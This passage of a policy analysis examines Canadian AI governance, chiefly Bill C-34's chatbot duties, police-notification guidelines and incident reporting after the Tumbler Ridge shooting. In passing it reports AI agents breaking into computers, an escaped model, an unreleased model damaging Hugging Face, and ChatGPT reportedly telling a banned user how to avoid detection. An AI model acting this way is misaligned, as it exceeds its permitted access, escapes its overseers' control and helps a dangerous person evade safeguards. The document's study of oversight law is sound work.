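The $50 million is a large increase for a body whose research programme awarded $2.4 million in its first year. It could pay for the engineers the government would need under any future law to understand a report about an escaped model. But critics told Osman (2026) that the strategy failed to put guardrails around the technology, and they were right about incident reporting.

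Geist (2026) warned in June of the opposite mistake, that mandatory reporting could turn AI companies into "surveillance arms of the state". He would require companies to disclose their policies and hold them liable for failing to follow those policies. Liability would fix one defect of Solomon's approach, because OpenAI would then face legal consequences for breaking its commitments. Geist's concern is about watching users, so it applies much less to a duty to report that a model has broken into somebody's computers.

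### Statements since September 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents and public warnings from AI company leaders changed the debate in September. On 16 September, Solomon said the growing appetite for AI regulation was a "good thing", according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, he had said that Canada wouldn't act alone on AI governance if the United States and China weren't interested, rdnewsNOW reported.

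Solomon and Carney put most of their effort into an international approach. Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates oversight of banks and markets across countries. Solomon discussed the idea with his counterparts from the G7 group of large, wealthy democracies and said the board would evaluate AI models before companies release them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members, let alone private companies. A similar board for AI could help governments share incident reports, but each country would still need its own law to make developers file them.

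When reporters asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). He also cited a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, three times what the strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute. This research may eventually make dangerous incidents rarer, but it doesn't give Ottawa a way to learn of those that happen in the meantime.

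Solomon made his fullest recent statement at a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November. Jäger (2026) reports in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* that when a reporter asked about safeguards, Solomon acknowledged "a real concern" that advanced models might go rogue. As domestic responses, he cited his privacy bill, the planned regulator and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose work he said includes "incident reporting". He also listed incident reporting among the tasks of the proposed international board. He did not mention a separate AI safety law, and neither he nor Carney appears to have committed to one by early December.

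It isn't clear what Solomon meant by the institute's incident reporting. The institute could study how other countries collect reports, or it could receive reports from companies that volunteer them. The strategy doesn't require developers to report incidents.

### What he could do under his present powers

The minister could, without waiting for Parliament, ask the institute to open a confidential channel for near misses and invite the large developers to use it. Companies already share some of this information with other governments, and OpenAI briefed Canadian officials after the report about the national library. With a standing channel, a developer's security team would at least know whom to call in Ottawa.

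The government has firmer leverage through federal contracts. A department that buys an AI system could require the supplier to report serious failures within a few days, including failures of the same model elsewhere, and could end the contract if the supplier hid one. These terms wouldn't bind companies that sell nothing to the government, but they would quickly create an enforceable duty for some developers, and officials could learn from the first reports before drafting a wider law.

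Solomon could also publish the institute's review of OpenAI, with trade secrets and security details removed, or say so if the institute never finished it. But he can't promise a company that plaintiffs won't be able to use its reports in court, and he can't punish a company that doesn't report. He would need a statute to do either. Without these powers, a company's lawyers will often advise it to keep its worst incidents to itself.

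## Bill C-34 and the proposals to go further

Parliament is studying a bill that would give a regulator some of the powers Solomon lacks. Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. On 5 December it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would then need approval from the House and the Senate, and a cabinet order to bring it into force.

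The bill is mostly about social media, and its main measure is a temporary ban on accounts for people under 16, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). It also includes duties for chatbots, and several clauses deal with telling the police about dangerous users.

### What a chatbot company would have to do

Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) defines chatbot services as publicly available AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship with a user, such as friendship or therapy. ChatGPT almost certainly qualifies, because a system only has to be capable of simulating such a relationship. Cabinet would set the number of users at which the duties apply. It could also extend them to a smaller service that posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

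When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or badly injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available to talk right then. A chatbot that suggested getting help but kept talking would break this rule. The bill sets no minimum length for the interruption, unlike the 20 minutes in California's PAUSE Act, so a user could perhaps dismiss the message and continue.

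The test is wider for suicide than for violence. Expressing suicidal thoughts is enough to trigger the interruption, but a user who thinks about hurting other people has to express an *intention* to do it. Someone who wrote that he often imagined shooting his classmates might not trigger it. Requiring intention avoids interrupting many novelists and people who are just angry, but it also misses some very worrying conversations.

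Companies would also need adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content, such as incitement to violence, or behave in certain harmful ways. The listed behaviours include posing as a human, using manipulation to build an emotional attachment, and encouraging suicide or serious violence.

Each company would have to describe all this in a digital safety plan, submit it to the new Digital Safety Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would have to include the "criteria and processes, if any" that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about a possible killer or attacker. If the company had notified the police, the plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the name of each police agency and the circumstances.

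The public version must leave out the circumstances of a notification and anything else about it that could prejudice a criminal investigation. The company may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. It might argue that this includes its detailed criteria, in which case only the Commission would see them in full. Some secrecy may be reasonable, because users who know the exact criteria can word their messages to avoid meeting them. Even so, the public would learn more than it does from OpenAI's rounded worldwide total for a single quarter.

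### Disclosing a threshold without having to meet one

No clause requires a company to make a threat report. The words "if any" mean that a company with no process for contacting the police can comply by saying so, and a company that refers only users who name a victim, a weapon and a date can comply by describing that test.

The bill requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what it should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The harm has to be grave, but the threshold is otherwise very loose. Suspicion is enough, the risk can be small, and the danger can be years away.

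This wording easily covers the user who described shootings on four evenings, because both reviewers thought there was a real chance of a shooting. None of the five older rules clearly required a company to report that user. The guidelines could be narrower than the wording, since the Commission has to specify which circumstances call for a notification. It could, for instance, require some sign of preparation.

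The penalties apply to breaches of the Act, the regulations and the Commission's orders, so a company that ignored the guidelines would not commit a violation. But if victims of an attack sued the company, their lawyers could cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The Commission might be able to make referrals compulsory without another vote in Parliament, but a company that challenged such a regulation would have a good chance of winning. The bill lets the Commission make binding regulations on how chatbot companies must address users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and calling the police is one obvious way to do so. But other parts of the bill suggest that this power does not cover compulsory referrals. The Commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner before it issues the police guidelines, but not before it makes these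 regulations. The bill also requires a later review to recommend whether companies should have an obligation to notify the police, which would be odd if the Commission could already impose one.

The guidelines could also conflict with PIPEDA. Voluntary guidelines don't make a disclosure "required by law", so a company would still need PIPEDA's exception for emergencies or the one for offences. A suspicion that a user might be violent one day may fit neither. The Commission could avoid this conflict by keeping its guidelines within the exceptions, but the bill doesn't require it to. The bill also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits if it contacts the police in good faith.

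The bill doesn't require system incident reports either. A company would have to assess the risks of its chatbot and summarise its research on harmful behaviour, but only in a periodic plan and only for a service the public can use. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased, so this requirement wouldn't cover it. The Commission could require more information in the plans, perhaps including a list of serious failures, but a plan might arrive months after an agent had broken into a server.

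### The Digital Safety Commission

The Commission would have three to five full-time members. Cabinet would appoint them for renewable terms of up to five years and choose the chair, and could remove a member only for cause. This limit on removal would protect members who made unpopular decisions, though a member who wanted a second term would have some reason to avoid displeasing the government. The minister could request reports and much of the Commission's information, but could not decide a case against a company.

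Until the chair and at least two other members were in office, the chair alone could use all the Commission's powers. One person could therefore write the police guidelines, after consulting the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner. If the chair rejected any of the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, the chair would have to tell the Privacy Commissioner why.

The guidelines would direct companies to the RCMP, which doesn't police cities such as Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver. A single national contact would save companies from finding the right force themselves, but the RCMP would need a fast way to pass reports to that force.

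The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists "auditing for compliance" among the Commission's tasks. The Commission's inspectors could demand documents from anyone who had them. With a warrant or the occupant's consent, they could also enter a company's premises or connect to its systems remotely. The Commission could summon witnesses and hear evidence under oath. If it had reasonable grounds to believe that a company was breaking the Act, it could order the company to comply and have the Federal Court enforce the order.

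The maximum penalty for a violation would be $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. Disobeying an order, obstructing an inspector or misleading the Commission would be an offence punishable by a fine of up to $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company could defend itself by showing it had exercised due diligence.

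These powers are much stronger than any Solomon has, but the Commission could use them only to enforce the duties in the Act. For example, it could fine OpenAI for leaving its referral criteria out of its plan, but not for having bad criteria.

### Which minister would be responsible

The heritage minister would be responsible for the Digital Safety Act unless cabinet chose someone else. Miller, who sponsored the bill, is the obvious candidate. The bill gives no role to Solomon, the AI minister, but cabinet could assign him responsibility by order. Under his own privacy bill, C-36, an enlarged Commission would report to him.

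Cabinet would decide how many users a service needs before the Act applies to it, what the Commission charges companies, and when the Act takes effect. It could also exempt chatbots that serve only a specified purpose, which might include a bank's customer-service assistant. Cabinet would not write the police guidelines, so Solomon would have no formal say in them even as a member of cabinet.

### What would have changed in Tumbler Ridge

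Suppose the bill had been in force since early 2025, with ChatGPT among the regulated services and the police guidelines already published.

| Event | What the bill would have done | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| Van Rootselaar writes about violence | Required an interruption if she expressed an intention | Some, for the clearest messages |
| OpenAI bans the account in June 2025 | Probably recommended a referral | Uncertain, because OpenAI could refuse |
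| She opens a second account | Nothing, unless regulations covered returning users | Probably none |
| ChatGPT reportedly explains how to avoid detection | Nothing specific, unless the Commission added this to the list of harmful behaviours | Depends on the regulations |
| Ottawa learns of the banned account | Let the Commission demand records and testimony | Large, but after the deaths |

In one message from spring 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she enjoyed thinking about a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI could have argued that this was a thought and not an intention. In another message, she named a shopping mall and wrote that she was going to carry out a shooting there, which would clearly have required an interruption. OpenAI says ChatGPT often urged her to seek help anyway, so one more suggestion might have achieved little. A crisis worker could have questioned her and called the police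 if her answers were alarming, but only if she had chosen to make contact.

The decision not to call the police in June 2025 is harder to judge. Guidelines close to the bill's wording would probably have recommended a referral, because some employees reportedly saw signs of real violence, but OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the guidelines. Its digital safety plan wouldn't have revealed that choice, because a company has to count only the notifications it makes, not those it rejects. However, the staff who reportedly wanted to call the RCMP would have had an official standard to show the company's leaders.

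If others at OpenAI overruled its investigators, as the lawsuits allege, a plan stating that the company referred all credible threats might have been misleading, and the Commission could have penalised the company for that. But someone would first have had to tell the Commission. Employees who make a submission can ask the Commission to keep their identities confidential, but only "a person in Canada" can make one, so an OpenAI employee in San Francisco would apparently have no right to that confidentiality. The bill also doesn't forbid companies from punishing employees who come forward.

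After the shooting, the Commission could have ordered OpenAI to produce its criteria and related records by a fixed date, while Solomon had to negotiate for them. OpenAI might have gone to court, as it did over the British Columbia privacy commissioner's order. Even so, the members of Parliament now studying the bill would have been more likely to know how the company made its decision.

### British Columbia's demands

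British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in June that the bill couldn't come soon enough, even though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) quoted her as saying that the case "highlights the urgent need for strong national safeguards". Eby had asked for a single national threshold with penalties, but Bill C-34 offers a national guideline that companies can decline to follow without penalty.

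The bill leaves the question of a binding duty to its first review, which the minister must start within three years of the Act taking effect. The review must examine how well companies' own measures get dangerous content to the police and recommend whether to make notification compulsory. Waiting makes some sense because the plans would show how many reports different criteria produce, which nobody outside the companies knows today.

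But if the Act took effect in July 2027, the review could start as late as July 2030. If the review took six months, the minister would then have another year to give Parliament the report, so the recommendation might not arrive until January 2032, almost six years after the shooting. The evidence would also have a large gap, because companies don't have to state in their plans how many worrying users they decided not to report.

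Parliament could shorten the wait by making a narrow reporting duty binding now. Developers would have to report any user who trained reviewers reasonably believe is likely to kill or badly injure someone, and guidelines would cover the rest. This would give Eby a threshold enforced by penalties.

Sharma has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A province can't do this because criminal law is a federal responsibility. A new offence could cover a company's failure to report a dangerous user or to stop its chatbot from helping one. Either offence would show how seriously the public takes these failures, and might allow prosecutors to charge an executive as well as the company.

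However, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, usually proof of what the accused knew or intended. A prosecutor would have to disprove OpenAI's account of what its reviewers believed, or show that the company was so careless that its belief was no excuse. If reviewers risked prosecution for staying silent, they would probably report almost everyone. An offence of helping an attacker would avoid that problem, but a court would have to decide what the company knew about replies that no employee had read. Regulatory penalties seem better suited to most of these cases, with criminal charges for companies that lie or destroy evidence.

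### Whether better design matters more than police reports

Taylor Owen's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy considers design duties more important than reports to the police. There are good reasons for this view. Better design can change how a chatbot responds to every user, including those the software never flags. It doesn't require anyone to send private conversations to the police, and it can take effect long before a user becomes dangerous enough to report. If ChatGPT did explain to a banned user how to avoid detection, OpenAI could fix that without identifying any future attackers.

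The Tumbler Ridge case also shows the limits of safer chatbot design. ChatGPT often refused Van Rootselaar's requests, and she still carried out the attack. A chatbot can withhold advice and suggest a crisis line, but it can't visit a house or take away a gun. Once trained staff believe that a user may kill someone, improving the chatbot's next reply is no substitute for telling the police.

A design duty and a reporting duty don't compete much, because the first mainly occupies engineers and the second reviewers. If Parliament had time for only one, choosing the design duty would be defensible because it would reach far more people. But Bill C-34 already contains design duties, so members of Parliament can add a narrow reporting duty without giving them up.

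### Monitoring, penalties and the Charter

*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that the duty to interrupt dangerous conversations will force companies to monitor everything, and that the penalties will affect what users can realistically discuss. Under the bill, companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content, but this protection doesn't clearly cover the searching needed to find conversations to interrupt. The bill defines "harmful content" as seven specific types of material. An adult's private thoughts of suicide are not among them, and a private statement of violent intent probably isn't either, unless it could lead someone to act.

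The critics are right that software would have to check every conversation. This is less alarming than it sounds because a chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it. Privacy suffers more if the company logs each interruption or has staff read the messages. The bill doesn't expressly require either, but companies must keep records to show that they comply, and those could easily include a log of interruptions. A company with such a log would find it hard to claim later that it knew nothing about a user, so it might review and report more people to protect itself.

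The penalties encourage companies to interrupt too often. A company could be fined up to 3% of revenue for missing a user who expressed an intention to kill, but would normally face no penalty for interrupting a crime writer. In the worked example, software alone flagged about 15,000 harmless users a year. If every flag led to an interruption, the chatbot would give all of them a crisis number, which would annoy many of them but do far less harm than a visit from the police.

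The penalties don't directly encourage over-reporting to the police, because a company can't be fined for failing to notify them. That would change if Parliament made notification compulsory without changing the present wording. The standard, "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk", could apply to nearly anyone who writes seriously about violence, and a company facing a billion-dollar penalty would have little reason to interpret it narrowly.

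A small amendment would help with the interruptions. Under the social media duties, companies don't have to adopt measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression. The chatbot duties lack this exception, and Parliament could extend it to them.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's official account of the bill's effects on Charter rights, was published on 19 October, two days before the House began its main debate. It lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search or seizure among the main rights affected. It discusses possible effects and justifications, but is explicitly not a legal opinion that the bill is constitutional. It also acknowledges that amendments may raise further questions. A compulsory threat report would certainly do so, because the state would be ordering companies to hand over conversations that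 they are only asked to share under the guidelines.

### The decisions left for later

Geist supports the bill's basic approach of holding companies to a legal duty to act responsibly, but objects that Parliament would be voting on a law with many of its main terms missing. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), his testimony to the committee on 1 December, he counted 50 key decisions left for later, 19 for Cabinet and 31 for a Commission that doesn't exist yet.

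Miller has defended this approach. During the October debate, a Conservative member asked what standards a social media company would have to meet to avoid the ban on younger users. *Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) quotes Miller's reply that the way to protect children is to have a regulator that "can put together precisely these guidelines". Miller added that the committee might decide some of the standards itself.

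Miller's approach is sensible for technical details. A method for detecting violent intent that works in 2027 may be useless a year later, and a commission can change a regulation much faster than Parliament can change an Act.

It is much less sensible to let the Commission decide when a company should tell the police what someone wrote in private. That decision depends mainly on how much privacy people should give up to prevent violence, which is a question for elected members. The Commission would have to publish its draft regulations and let the public comment on them, but that requirement doesn't cover the police guidelines, so civil liberties groups, victims' families and provincial governments might first see them when they were final. The committee could require the Commission to publish the guidelines in draft.

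### What the committee could still change

Miller repeatedly told the committee he was open to amendments. The governing Liberals have a majority, so MediaPolicy.ca expects him to decide which ones succeed. The site's account of the hearings focuses mostly on the age limit, the definition of hate and the design of social media. Laidlaw, for example, advised requiring the plans to cover addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge in his evidence, but no amendment on reporting to the police appears to be public.

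That may partly reflect who has responded to the bill. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, which prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, lists early reactions from Google, Meta and groups concerned with children's health and welfare. Their main interest is what children see online, which usually has little to do with threat reports.

The simplest way to make reporting compulsory would be to change "should notify" to "must notify", but doing this without also raising the threshold would be a mistake. Some smaller changes would improve the bill even if reporting stayed voluntary. Parliament could delete "if any" and require every large chatbot company to have a written process. It could also require companies to count the cases in which a reviewer recommended a referral and someone else refused it. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the Commission would have learned more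 from that number than from the total of completed referrals. Parliament could also let employees outside Canada make confidential submissions.

A duty to report system incidents would be harder to add. Under House of Commons rules, a committee studying a bill after second reading can't accept amendments that go beyond the bill's scope. Bill C-34 regulates services that people in Canada use, while many of the worst failures of 2026 involved models in training or testing. The committee might be able to require reports when a public chatbot causes serious harm. A rule about unreleased models and stolen weights would probably need a separate bill, and the government has not introduced one.
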